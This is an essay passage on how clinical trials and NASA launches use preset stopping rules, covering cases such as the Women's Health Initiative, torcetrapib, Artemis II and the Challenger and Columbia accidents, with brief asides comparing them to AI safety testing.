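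There is a reasonable case for treating harm differently from recruitment, because a simple count of harmful events would miss how severe each one was. The main danger of these drugs is bleeding, and the trial's definition of major bleeding includes both bleeding into a critical organ and bleeding that sends someone to an emergency service. One bleed in the brain could matter more than several of the milder kind. But because nobody wrote down how much harm would be too much, an outsider can't check afterwards whether the committee should have acted sooner.

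A committee may also have good reasons to continue after a result has crossed a boundary. In *Decisions About Early Termination*, Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues discuss trials that compare treatments already in wide use. Stopping such a trial early could leave the question unsettled, because doctors who are used to one treatment may not change their practice on the basis of a small trial. One group may also appear to suffer more harm only because its members have more contact with trial staff and so more chances to report problems.

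The argument for writing rules early was that people with a stake in the result will explain away bad news, and this kind of discretion seems to undermine it. The usual defence is that the committee has no such stake. That is persuasive for the committee's recommendation but less so for the final decision, because the sponsor makes it and may have spent years and large sums on the treatment.

### The Women's Health Initiative

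In the 1990s many doctors believed hormone pills protected women from heart disease after menopause. The Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme, tested this by giving 16,608 women either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The investigators hoped the pills would reduce heart disease, and their main safety concern was breast cancer. They also had to consider strokes, blood clots in the lungs, broken hips and other cancers, and the pills might well increase some of these while reducing others.

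The monitoring board for the Women's Health Initiative hormone trials had no standard stopping boundary for weighing a prevented hip fracture against an additional stroke. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how statisticians prepared imaginary sets of results for a trial with about two-thirds of its data. For each set, board members said whether they would stop, continue or be unable to decide. Their answers depended mostly on heart disease and breast cancer, so the statisticians wrote a plan that reflected this.

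Under the plan, the board would consider stopping for harm only if two things happened:

- The result for a single disease crossed its boundary. These were O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, which allowed a 10% error rate for harm, against 5% for benefit.
- A "global index" also pointed towards harm, with a z below −1.0. The index recorded when each woman first had any of the monitored diseases or died of another cause. (In this trial a negative z meant that women on hormones were doing worse.)

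A z below −1.0 is weak evidence, since it would occur by chance about 16% of the time at any one look. The index was meant to keep the board from ending the trial over one disease when the pills were doing more good than harm overall. It was crude, because a broken hip counted as much as a stroke. The board formally approved the plan in early 1998, after the first interim analysis, which is later than the FDA now recommends. According to Anderson and colleagues, though, the plan had been nearly final for a year.

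The first serious warning was about heart disease, which the hormone pills were supposed to prevent. In August 1998, another trial of the same hormones, in women who already had heart disease, reported more coronary disease in the first year among those taking hormones than among those taking placebo. The Women's Health Initiative data suggested a similar pattern, but the planned test was poor at detecting it. Its designers had assumed that hormones would take years to affect disease and that any early difference was probably due to chance. They therefore gave little weight to events soon after enrolment and more to later ones, with full weight after three years for heart disease and ten years for cancer. The board also asked for unweighted results.

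By early 2000, the unweighted results for heart disease and stroke had passed −1.96, the limit for a single test. The global index had also crossed its limit, but no individual disease had crossed the limit the plan set for it, so the plan gave no grounds for stopping. The board recommended telling the women about the unexpected risks while the trial continued, and did so again in 2001. Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, write that the board spent several years deliberating over what to recommend about this harm.

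The analysis of April 2002 met both conditions. The z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, past its boundary of −2.32, and the global index pointed towards harm. The board unanimously recommended stopping, and the trial's sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, announced in July that the trial was ending about three years early. Investigators estimated that the pills caused about eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer a year for every 10,000 women who took them.

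The decision depended heavily on the weighting. *State of the evidence 2017* gives the increase in breast cancer risk as 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 59%. The corresponding unweighted z of about −1.95 would not have crossed the boundary. The weighted test gave a much stronger result because the additional cancers appeared mostly in later years, as the designers had expected. They had wrongly assumed that effects on heart disease would also be delayed, so the weighting obscured that harm.

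*Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* reports that the 2002 stop also greatly affected an Estonian hormone trial, which had finished recruiting 1,823 women only half a year earlier. A parallel US trial, which tested oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, continued until 2004. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* attributes the 2002 stop to the board's recommendation, but the 2004 stop to the National Institutes of Health, the sponsor's parent agency. The agency acted because oestrogen was increasing strokes without protecting the heart.

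### Torcetrapib

The committee monitoring torcetrapib had a simpler decision. Pfizer had designed the drug to raise HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and tested it in ILLUMINATE, a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took a statin, an established cholesterol-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib. The new drug raised HDL by about 72% and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by about 25%.

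Torcetrapib also increased deaths. At the beginning of December 2006, the monitoring committee told Pfizer that 82 people on the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. With groups of equal size, that difference gives a z of about 2.7 and a P value of about 0.007, below the trial's limit of 0.01 for deaths. On 2 December Pfizer ended both the trial and the development of the drug, on which it had spent roughly $800 million. Two days earlier, its executives had promoted torcetrapib to investors as one of the company's most important products.

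That sequence suggests that keeping the accumulating deaths from managers worked. Managers who had seen them would have had a strong motive to dispute each one or to wait for more data. Instead, they learned of the problem from an independent committee that had already compared the deaths with a preset limit.

Pfizer could act within a day partly because the limit applied to deaths from any cause. Nobody had to weigh one disease against another, as the hormone board did, or explain how the drug was killing people. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, which may have contributed to the additional deaths, but the trial could not establish their cause.

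### Harms that nobody listed

A trial can prepare for an unknown danger by counting all deaths, which is why the Women's Health Initiative included "death from other causes" among its monitored outcomes. This method works only if enough people die to show a difference between the groups, and no trial that can detect an injury sooner should rely on it.

Sometimes there isn't time for a committee to meet. On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody intended for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. Staff gave the men their infusions about ten minutes apart. Each man began a violent immune reaction within about 90 minutes of his dose, and the men's organs later started to fail. All six survived after intensive care, though one lost his toes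 and parts of his fingers. Two other volunteers, who received a placebo, were unharmed.

The schedule was flawed because the reaction took about an hour to appear, and staff treated the other men before they could learn from the first. A two-hour gap between volunteers would probably have limited the injuries to one person instead of six. In 2006, a British expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended that researchers give a high-risk new drug to one person first and observe the effects before treating the next. European regulators adopted similar advice in 2007. The group also wanted researchers to base the starting dose not only on the amount that animals could tolerate, but also on the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans.

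Staggered dosing is a stopping rule built into the timetable, since the next person receives the drug only if someone decides to go ahead. Investigators don't have to list possible injuries in advance, but the gap between participants has to be longer than an injury takes to appear. For trials too short for ordinary committee meetings to be useful, the FDA suggests arrangements such as a pause before each increase in dose, so that the committee has time to review the results.

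In early September 2020, a British participant in the trials of the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. AstraZeneca paused vaccination in all the trials worldwide so that independent experts could review the case. The investigators had already paused once, in July, when another participant developed neurological symptoms that doctors later attributed to multiple sclerosis.

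A single case allows almost no statistical comparison. Transverse myelitis affects a few people in a million each year, so even one case among several thousand vaccinated people looks suspicious. But there are hundreds of rare diseases, and a few participants in a trial of that size will develop one of them by chance. The reviewers therefore had to consider medical details, such as how soon the symptoms followed the injection and whether an earlier illness could explain them.

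The British trial resumed on 12 September, when the independent reviewers and the UK medicines regulator judged it safe. The American trial stayed paused until 23 October while the FDA reviewed safety data from the trials around the world. No formula set the length of either pause, and regulators took six days in Britain and almost seven weeks in the United States to reach the same conclusion about the same vaccine.

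Independent neurologists eventually assessed three suspected cases from the trials and thought the vaccine might have caused one. They considered a link unlikely in the other two because one patient already had multiple sclerosis and the other had received the comparison vaccine.

The review could not detect a danger too rare to appear in the trials. By the end of March 2021, after more than 20 million doses, the UK regulator had counted 79 cases of an unusual clotting disorder, about four per million doses. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 12,000 people would have had only about a 5% chance of including at least one case.

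A committee can therefore miss a harm, or learn of it too late, but it can also act when a formula doesn't settle what to do. The hormone board warned women about heart disease although the plan didn't call for stopping the trial, and the vaccine reviewers had only a few patients to consider. Both had to improvise, which rules written in advance are supposed to prevent. Their decisions deserved more trust than a sponsor's would have, because they had access to information that the trial's staff did not and had little to gain from a favourable result.

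## How launch commit criteria and flight rules work

A launch team has to check thousands of readings in a few hours and has far less time for discussion than a data monitoring committee. NASA uses launch commit criteria during the countdown and flight rules for failures after liftoff.

### The form of a launch rule

Most of NASA's weather criteria for Artemis II combine a measurement, a limit, a length of time and sometimes an exception. The table gives four examples, the first of which governs tanking, the loading of liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. NASA's technical standard on lightning (NASA, 2023), which US military and commercial launches also follow, gives the full exceptions for the last two criteria.

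| Measurement | Limit | Duration | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature at 132.5 and 257.5 feet, before tanking | Below 41.4°F at both heights | Average over 24 hours | None listed |
| Air temperature at the same heights, before launch | Above 94.5°F at both heights | 30 consecutive minutes | None listed |
| Distance of lightning from the flight path | Within 10 nautical miles | Wait 30 minutes | The cloud that produced it is more than 10 nautical miles away, and nearby electric fields have stayed below 1,000 volts per metre for 15 minutes |
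| Electric field at the ground, within 5 nautical miles of the flight path | 1,000 volts per metre or more | Wait 15 minutes | Depends on the clouds and, from 1,500 volts per metre, on neighbouring instruments |

The instrument in the last row is a field mill, which measures the electric field near the ground. For readings between 1,000 and 1,500 volts per metre, the team can skip the wait if there are no opaque clouds within 10 nautical miles, or only low, warm ones that have not recently been part of a taller cloud. At 1,500 volts per metre or more, the team can skip it only if the sky is clear, just one mill reads high, and at least two working mills within 3 nautical miles of it read below 1,000. That pattern suggests a faulty instrument or a very local disturbance, since a charged cloud would affect several mills.

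The limit can also vary with other conditions. The lowest temperature at which Artemis II could launch ranged from 38°F to 49°F, and was lower in wind and humid air. The Space Shuttle had a similar rule, probably because moving air warms surfaces that the propellant has chilled. Well before Artemis II's launch day, NASA delayed a fuelling test during a cold spell to stay within the criteria, according to jatan.space's *How NASA has planned to keep Artemis II astronauts safe*.

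A trial continues unless its committee finds good reason to stop it, whereas under the lightning standard a launch can go ahead only if the operator has "clear and convincing evidence" that no criterion is violated. Missing data therefore counts against launching. If lightning strikes near the flight path and there is no working field mill within 5 nautical miles of the strike, the team cannot use the exception to the 30-minute wait.

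NASA also bars launch operators from choosing evidence or rules to get the answer they want. They may not switch off an instrument to appear to meet a rule. If an observer, ground sensor or radar detects precipitation, a negative result from another source does not cancel the detection. If it is unclear which of several rules applies to a cloud, the operator must apply them all. An AI developer who reruns a safety test until the result is clean is disregarding unfavorable evidence in the way these provisions forbid.

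Changing a lightning rule is possible but slow. A NASA programme needs formal approval to adapt one to its own rocket, and an operator who proposes an alternative must show that it is at least as safe.

No list covers every hazard, so the Artemis II criteria let the launch director judge hazards they don't list. The launch director can use this discretion to stop a launch that meets every criterion, but not to approve one that fails a criterion. The National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules* reprints a similar "good sense rule" that the Shuttle programme drafted in 1988.

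### The Artemis II countdown

The countdown clock runs in "T-minus" time, and it stops during a hold. Some holds are built into the schedule so the team can finish checks or fix small problems without postponing the launch. The team can also call an unplanned hold, recycle (set the clock back to an earlier point) or scrub (call off the day's attempt).

According to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026), launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson gave the "go" to start loading propellant (tanking) at 7:33 a.m. on 1 April. This was a go/no-go point like those Keyser described in Apollo, because a rocket full of propellant is far more dangerous than an empty one.

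Two problems appeared in the last two hours. The first involved the flight termination system, which lets officials on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course towards people. At 5:00 p.m. NASA reported a fault in the equipment that communicated with it. The launch was no-go without assurance that the system would work, but the countdown continued because the rocket would not need the system until it flew. Engineers devised a way to verify the link, ran the test and reported the problem resolved by 5:15.

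The second problem was a sensor reading that showed a battery in the launch abort system was hotter than expected. This system is a rocket that pulls the crew capsule away from a failing launcher. Newsday reported that the countdown could not go past the six-minute mark unless the team was confident in the batteries. Engineers concluded that the sensor was probably wrong and that the launch could go ahead.

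The battery decision depended more on judgement than the decision about the communication link, for which the team ran a test whose result could have stopped the launch. NASA reported only that engineers believed the battery sensor was at fault. They may have had excellent evidence, and the launch went well, but a team that wants to fly has a motive to blame the instrument. Writing a limit in advance settles which readings are acceptable, but people can still argue about whether a reading is accurate.

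With ten minutes left on the clock, the team extended a planned hold to finish its work. Blackwell-Thompson then polled the people responsible for each part of the launch, and every one of them answered "go". At 6:25 software called the ground launch sequencer took over. It issued commands in a fixed order and checked thousands of sensors. From then on, the team's options depended on when the clock stopped:

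| Clock stops | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| At T-6 minutes | Hold for as long as the launch window allows, keeping six minutes in reserve |
| Between T-6 minutes and T-1 minute 30 seconds | Hold for up to three minutes, or recycle to T-10 minutes |
| After T-1 minute 30 seconds, but before the automated launch sequencer takes over | Recycle to T-10 minutes if enough of the window remains |
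| After the automated launch sequencer takes over, at about T-30 seconds | Scrub for the day |

The team set these responses in advance, along with the limits, so if a reading went outside its limit 20 seconds before liftoff, nobody would have to decide then whether to wait and try again. Artemis II needed none of these responses and lifted off at 6:35.

Scrubbing a launch is also a much smaller setback than stopping a trial for harm, because a scrub postpones the mission, while the trial usually never restarts. Starlust's *What happens if Artemis II launch is scrubbed tonight?* quotes NASA's test director, Jeff Spaulding, as saying that the team had four launch attempts available in six days.

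Launch teams also have frequent practice at stopping. Roeder and McNamara report in *A Survey of the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that the lightning rules alone had scrubbed nearly 5% of launches from Cape Canaveral and Kennedy Space Center and delayed 35%. In the mid-2000s, a scrub cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million, depending on the rocket. Managers who see a rule stop a launch every year are less likely to treat the next one as a crisis, but frequent delays also give them an incentive to look for exceptions.

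### What flight rules settle

A fault that would have held the countdown needs a different response after liftoff, when waiting is no longer possible, and the safest one may be to continue the flight. Flight rules specify the action to take for a given failure in a given phase of flight.

Keyser defines them as agreements between NASA managers, astronauts, flight controllers and the companies that built the spacecraft. According to NASA's *Mission Rules* (1969) for a craft that astronauts used to practise Moon landings, the purpose was to minimise "real-time rationalization" when something went wrong. One rule barred flying the craft with a known malfunction unless the malfunction in no way compromised the safety of the planned flight.

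Under the Apollo 11 rule on lost data, the response depended on the phase of flight. During the descent, the astronauts were to either abort or land, depending on when the failure happened. If they lost all data after landing, they were to lift off at the next opportunity.

Flight rules are more useful when they include the reasoning behind them. The National Academies reprinted Shuttle flight rule 4-64, on landing weather, with explanations under each part. Its crosswind limit for a daylight landing was 12 knots, because simulator tests at NASA's Ames centre had found that the Shuttle's handling became marginal at that point. The limit fell to 10 knots if one of the Shuttle's hydraulic power units had failed. Losing a second unit would leave the crew with less steering and braking, so the lower limit left extra margin in case that happened.

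Writing down this rationale helps controllers tell when a limit is out of date. If engineers improved the Shuttle's steering, they could see from the rationale which simulations to repeat before raising the 12-knot crosswind limit. Without the rationale, they would have to guess whether the limit came from a test, a calculation or someone's caution.

The same rule required both the observed weather and the forecast for landing time to be acceptable, so a violation in either meant a "no-go". The TGC-fast trial's rule, by contrast, applied only if both of its death figures crossed the limit. Acting on either of two warnings produces more false alarms than requiring both, but misses fewer real problems. That makes sense when a false alarm means waiting another day.

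NASA also separated rules for every mission from rules for a particular one. For example, the *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007) covers a single Shuttle visit to the International Space Station and supplements several standing volumes. This separation meant a crew could rely on familiar responses and learn only the additions.

Someone still needs authority to depart from a rule that turns out to be wrong in flight. By long-standing NASA practice, the flight director, who runs mission control, may take any action necessary for the crew's safety and the mission's success. This authority has to be broader than a launch director's discretion over the weather because controllers can't wait or reset the countdown during a flight, and they may face a situation where following a rule is more dangerous than breaking it.

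### Ways out during ascent

Many flight rules concern aborts, and the abort options change as the rocket climbs. On Artemis II, the launch abort system became available 5 minutes 20 seconds before liftoff, and the rocket was to discard it 3 minutes 13 seconds after liftoff. After that, the crew would have had to use the spacecraft's own engines to escape.

The Shuttle had no such escape rocket. If an engine failed early in the ascent, the crew could turn back and land at Kennedy Space Center, an abort called "return to launch site". If it failed later, they could cross the Atlantic and land in Europe or Africa, or, later still, fly almost once around the Earth before landing. Each option needed a runway with acceptable weather, so controllers checked the abort sites before launch, and bad weather across the Atlantic could delay a launch even when skies were clear in Florida.

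Rule 4-64 made a runway unavailable for either of the first two aborts if there was a thunderstorm within 20 nautical miles. For the trip around the Earth, the distance was 30 nautical miles. The extra 10 miles allowed for a less reliable forecast, because the landing would come 90 to 125 minutes after the decision instead of 20 to 40.

The rule could also relax a weather limit when the alternative was worse. After one engine failed, controllers might have switched off the automatic limits that would shut down the remaining engines if they ran outside their safe range. In that case, the crew could head for a runway hidden by cloud or fog, provided that two navigation aids there were working, because this was judged less risky than running the engines unprotected for longer. In normal conditions, the same weather would have closed the runway.

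Stopping a clinical trial returns patients to the usual care, but a Shuttle crew that aborted had to survive the abort, so the threshold for aborting depended on how dangerous the abort would be. An AI developer can halt a training run more safely, but switching off a system that many people already depend on could also do harm.

### The Apollo 11 alarms

The Apollo 11 landing on 20 July 1969 shows that preparation can greatly speed up a decision. During the descent, the lunar module's guidance computer displayed a "1202" program alarm, and the astronauts asked mission control what it meant. The computer had more work than it could finish, so it was restarting and dropping less important tasks, but it continued to guide the spacecraft.

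Earlier that month, trainers had triggered a similar alarm in a simulation. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, had called for an abort, and the review found that the crew could have landed. The flight director, Gene Kranz, told the team to work out how to respond to the computer's alarms, and an engineer, Jack Garman, listed the alarms with their responses.

When the real alarm appeared, Garman recognised it as one that allowed the landing to continue if it did not keep recurring and the guidance was still working. Bales called "go", and the crew had an answer within about half a minute of first reporting the alarm. More alarms followed, and the controllers gave the same answer.

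The same controller faced a similar alarm without the list in the simulation and with it in flight, which allows a rough comparison. In the simulation, he aborted a landing that could have succeeded. One rehearsal and one flight cannot show how often this happens, but they show that a prepared rule can prevent an unnecessary stop as well as an unsafe continuation. The controllers also needed to understand the computer well enough to know which tasks it would drop. If nobody had understood the alarm, they could only have written a rule to abort or to continue without knowing the risk.

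### Where the limits come from

The lightning rules came mostly from accidents. Before Apollo 12, the only such rule was to avoid flying through thunderstorms and the towering clouds that produce them. On 14 November 1969, lightning struck Apollo 12 twice, 36.5 and 52 seconds after liftoff, according to Live Science's *Lightning Strikes Almost Killed the Apollo 12 Mission*. The strikes knocked systems offline, but the crew recovered and completed the mission.

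The rocket had triggered the lightning itself. A rocket and its hot exhaust form a long electrical conductor, which concentrates the electric field around it. Roeder and McNamara explain that this can set off a strike in a field a hundred times weaker than natural lightning requires. A cloud that would never have produced lightning on its own can therefore destroy a rocket. NASA responded with rules for several kinds of cloud that the old rule had not covered.

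Those rules did not prevent Atlas-Centaur 67 from launching in a rainstorm on 26 March 1987 with a naval communications satellite. According to *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident*, the rocket triggered a lightning flash about 48 seconds into the flight, which sent a stray signal into the guidance computer. The rocket turned sideways and began to break up. The Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket* reported that the rocket cost $78 million and the satellite $83 million. Their combined cost equals that of about 160 scrubs at $1 million each.

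The Air Force and NASA then formed a panel of independent experts on atmospheric electricity and in 1988 revised the rules extensively. By 2023, according to NASA, no other rocket launched in the United States had triggered or intercepted lightning. Two strikes were confirmed in the roughly 18 years from Apollo 12 to Atlas-Centaur 67. At that rate, about four more would have been expected by 2023, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. Two strikes are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and rockets changed over those decades, but the record suggests that the revised rules work.

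Lightning launch commit criteria work even though the launch team cannot directly measure what matters most, the electric field high in the atmosphere. According to Weather Modification History's *Triggered Lightning Avoidance for Space Launches*, there was no way to measure it from the ground, so the rules relied on weather conditions instead. Cloud type, cloud temperature and distance serve as surrogates for the field, as lingering bacteria did for death in the CAMERA2 trial.

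Researchers could check these surrogates by flying instruments through the clouds, and the results led to some limits being loosened and others tightened. Flights from 1990 to 1992 showed that some rules were too strict. The rules had banned launches through cumulus clouds with tops colder than +5°C, and the revised version allowed launches through some clouds with tops as cold as −5°C. Flights in 2000 and 2001 showed that one rule was too lenient. The rules had defined the edge of a cloud by a radar reading of 10 units, but researchers found potentially dangerous fields where the reading was close to 5. In 2003 the authorities lowered the threshold to 0, which left a margin for error.

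One exception, introduced in 1993–94, allowed a team to launch with an electric field above 1,000 volts per metre if a "documented benign phenomenon" was causing it, but nobody had yet documented any. In the summer of 1996, high readings just after sunrise put a Shuttle launch at risk of being scrubbed. NASA then sent up balloons and confirmed that this "sunrise effect" was too shallow to trigger lightning, making it the first documented benign phenomenon.

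Other limits reflect how much risk officials will accept. Under the draft Shuttle criteria, officials used weather data to estimate the danger to the public if the rocket exploded near the ground. They had to hold or scrub the launch if the estimate exceeded one death per 100,000. The commander of the launch range had to evaluate the risk if the estimate fell between one per 100,000 and one per million. Tests could help estimate the probability, but someone still had to decide how much risk to people living nearby was acceptable.

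### The certified envelope

Many of the remaining limits come from design work and tests. Engineers choose the conditions that a vehicle should withstand, then use tests and calculations to find out whether it can. The range of conditions in which they have shown that it works is called its certified envelope. The draft Shuttle criteria limited steady wind at liftoff to 22 knots and gusts to 32, and gave only a design requirement as the reason. A stronger wind might have been safe, but nobody would have had the evidence to say so.

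A launch can be kept inside the envelope by waiting for better weather or by building a tougher vehicle, which widens the envelope. In 1988, a National Academies panel supported further work to harden spacecraft electronics, which Apollo 12 and Atlas-Centaur 67 had shown to be vulnerable to lightning. But a wider envelope needs new tests, and a limit can be trusted only in conditions that its tests represent. This became a central issue when NASA launched the Shuttle Challenger in unusual cold.

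Launch commit criteria test only whether conditions and readings on launch day lie within limits that earlier work established. They do not test whether that work was right. A rocket can meet every criterion and still fail because of a design flaw that no test has revealed.

Artemis II shows how much the criteria leave out. NASA had used almost the same weather limits for Artemis I, which carried no crew. Adding four astronauts made the consequences of failure far worse, but it did not change how much wind or lightning the rocket could tolerate. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* notes that the rocket and capsule had flown together only once before, without a fully installed life support system. On that flight, the capsule's heat shield had also lost material unexpectedly during re-entry. Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, led an independent review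 of the problem and was reassured. His reassurance had to come from analysis and testing before launch day, because no sensor on the launch pad could show how the heat shield would behave ten days later.

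## How predefined criteria are waived, missed or revised

A written limit fails if people waive it, if it covers the wrong thing, or if they move it whenever a reading comes close. Before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986, a NASA manager repeatedly issued waivers, which are formal permissions to proceed when a written criterion is not met. No criterion covered the danger that led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. Between the first two Artemis flights, NASA quadrupled the concentration of leaking hydrogen it would tolerate, a change that may well have been justified.

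### The O-ring waivers

The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were made of steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. On 28 January 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster leaked. The Shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to the 1970s. Engineers at NASA and at Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one. Thiokol later calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and found in a laboratory test that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. In 1984 NASA accepted some erosion on future flights, with a margin of about 5%.

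In June 1985 engineers opened a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The main O-ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, almost twice the supposed maximum. The backup O-ring had held but was also eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on the Shuttle, then waived it for six flights in a row. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

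He did this because he believed that the ring had been unable to seal from the start, and that the pre-launch leak check had missed this because putty in the joint held back the air. Doubling the check's pressure to 200 pounds per square inch would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. But it also left holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights when NASA checked them at the original 50 pounds, and on 88% when it checked them at 200 pounds.

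When the Commission asked Mulloy what a constraint meant, he said it required reviewing new observations before each flight and confirming that they were within past experience. That is a much weaker condition than the written one, because rings that burned on every flight could meet it once burning had become part of past experience.

Mulloy had both imposed the constraint and waived it. NASA's procedures required him to report constraints to the senior managers responsible for the launch, but they knew about neither decision. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, even though nobody had fixed it. A Thiokol engineer who had requested the closure told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to". Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but staff recorded the problem as closed anyway, five days before Challenger's last launch, so that launch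 went ahead with no waiver on record.

The waived constraint covered the nozzle joints, while Challenger's leak was in a field joint, one of those that workers assembled at the launch site. Enforcing the constraint would have grounded Challenger, but for a different fault from the one that caused the accident. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, identified the deeper mistake, which was that engineers kept trusting their calculation of maximum erosion for the field joints after the nozzle result had proved a similar calculation wrong.

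### What the temperature criteria covered

The day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at liftoff. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous flight, when soot had blown past the main ring in two field joints. NASA had written temperature limits, but none applied to the part the engineers were worried about:

| Temperature | Written limit | Launch day |
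|---|---|---|
| Air near the pad | 31°F, according to the launch director's testimony | 36°F |
| Average of the solid propellant | 40°F to 90°F | About 55°F, by Mulloy's account |
| O-rings in the field joints | None | About 31°F, by later calculation |
| Outer surface of the boosters | None | About 25°F on the left, 8°F on the right |

The air temperature used by the Presidential Commission, measured at a camera site about 1,000 feet from the pad, was within the limit. The team that inspected the pad for ice also measured the temperature of the booster surfaces but did not report the readings. Its leader told the Commission that this was because there was no requirement the readings could violate.

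That night Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued with Mulloy about what the 40°F propellant limit covered, which nobody had settled in advance. McDonald thought it should apply to every part of the booster. Mulloy replied that it applied only to the propellant. McDonald called this asinine, because so large a mass of propellant would barely cool even if the air fell to 100 below zero for several hours.

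The evidence about the rings was incomplete. In a Thiokol bench test that imitated the opening of a joint, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. Mulloy cited two other tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint. Someone also pointed out that soot had passed the rings on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, thought the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

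He could have made a stronger case from records that both organisations already had. That night the managers compared only the flights with ring damage, and saw no pattern. The Commission later added the undamaged flights to the comparison. Heat or gas had damaged field-joint rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be less than 1 in 200.

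Thiokol withdrew its advice against launching under questioning. According to the Commission's record of the teleconference, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch commit criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. One of them asked the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to think as a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers then made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

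Participants disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Thiokol's most senior manager at the meeting said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. But Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. If Lund is right, the meeting reversed the burden of proof by placing it on those who opposed the launch. NASA's lightning standard now places it on those who want to launch.

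Late that night Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, to tell him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. A written criterion covered the weather in the recovery area, and although it was only advisory, it required a discussion. Mulloy did not mention the two-hour argument about the O-rings, which concerned the crew's safety. He later explained that no launch commit criterion was at stake, so he considered it a matter for his own level of management.

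Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of that figure, and that he would have expected to find it in the criteria. The temperature problem, like the one that destroyed Columbia, therefore came more from a missing rule than from a broken one.

### Foam and the missing rule

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing roughly 1.7 pounds fell from the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

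The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that foam had come off the tank on more than 80% of the missions for which it had usable pictures. The Shuttle's original design requirements had prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the vehicle. But no launch criterion grounded the fleet when foam broke loose, and no flight rule required an inspection in orbit after a strike. Engineers repaired the damaged tiles after each landing, and managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem.

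In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters on the Shuttle Atlantis. Managers assigned engineers to find the cause, but did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve or explain it before the next launch. They then let the deadline for the analysis slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

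The missing flight rule mattered once Columbia was in orbit. Engineers who saw the strike on film wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. Mission managers asked whether there was a requirement for the pictures, found none, and stopped the request. To get the pictures, the engineers would have had to show that the damage was serious, which they could not do without the pictures. They relied instead on a computer model validated only for debris hundreds of times smaller.

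The crew might have died even with pictures. Workers were already preparing Atlantis for its next mission, and the Board judged that using it for a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. In the Board's tests, foam fired at a wing panel of the same type made a hole about 16 inches across.

After the accident, NASA inspected the Shuttle in orbit on every mission. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam again came off the tank but missed the Shuttle. This time NASA stopped flying for almost a year.

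### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this pattern, which she called the "normalization of deviance", in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and the Board drew on her work. A system behaves in a way its designers did not intend, engineers study the behaviour and find a reason to accept it, and the next flight goes well. The accepted behaviour then becomes the standard for judging the next surprise. People follow their procedures at each step, and only someone who compares the first standard with the latest can see how far it has moved.

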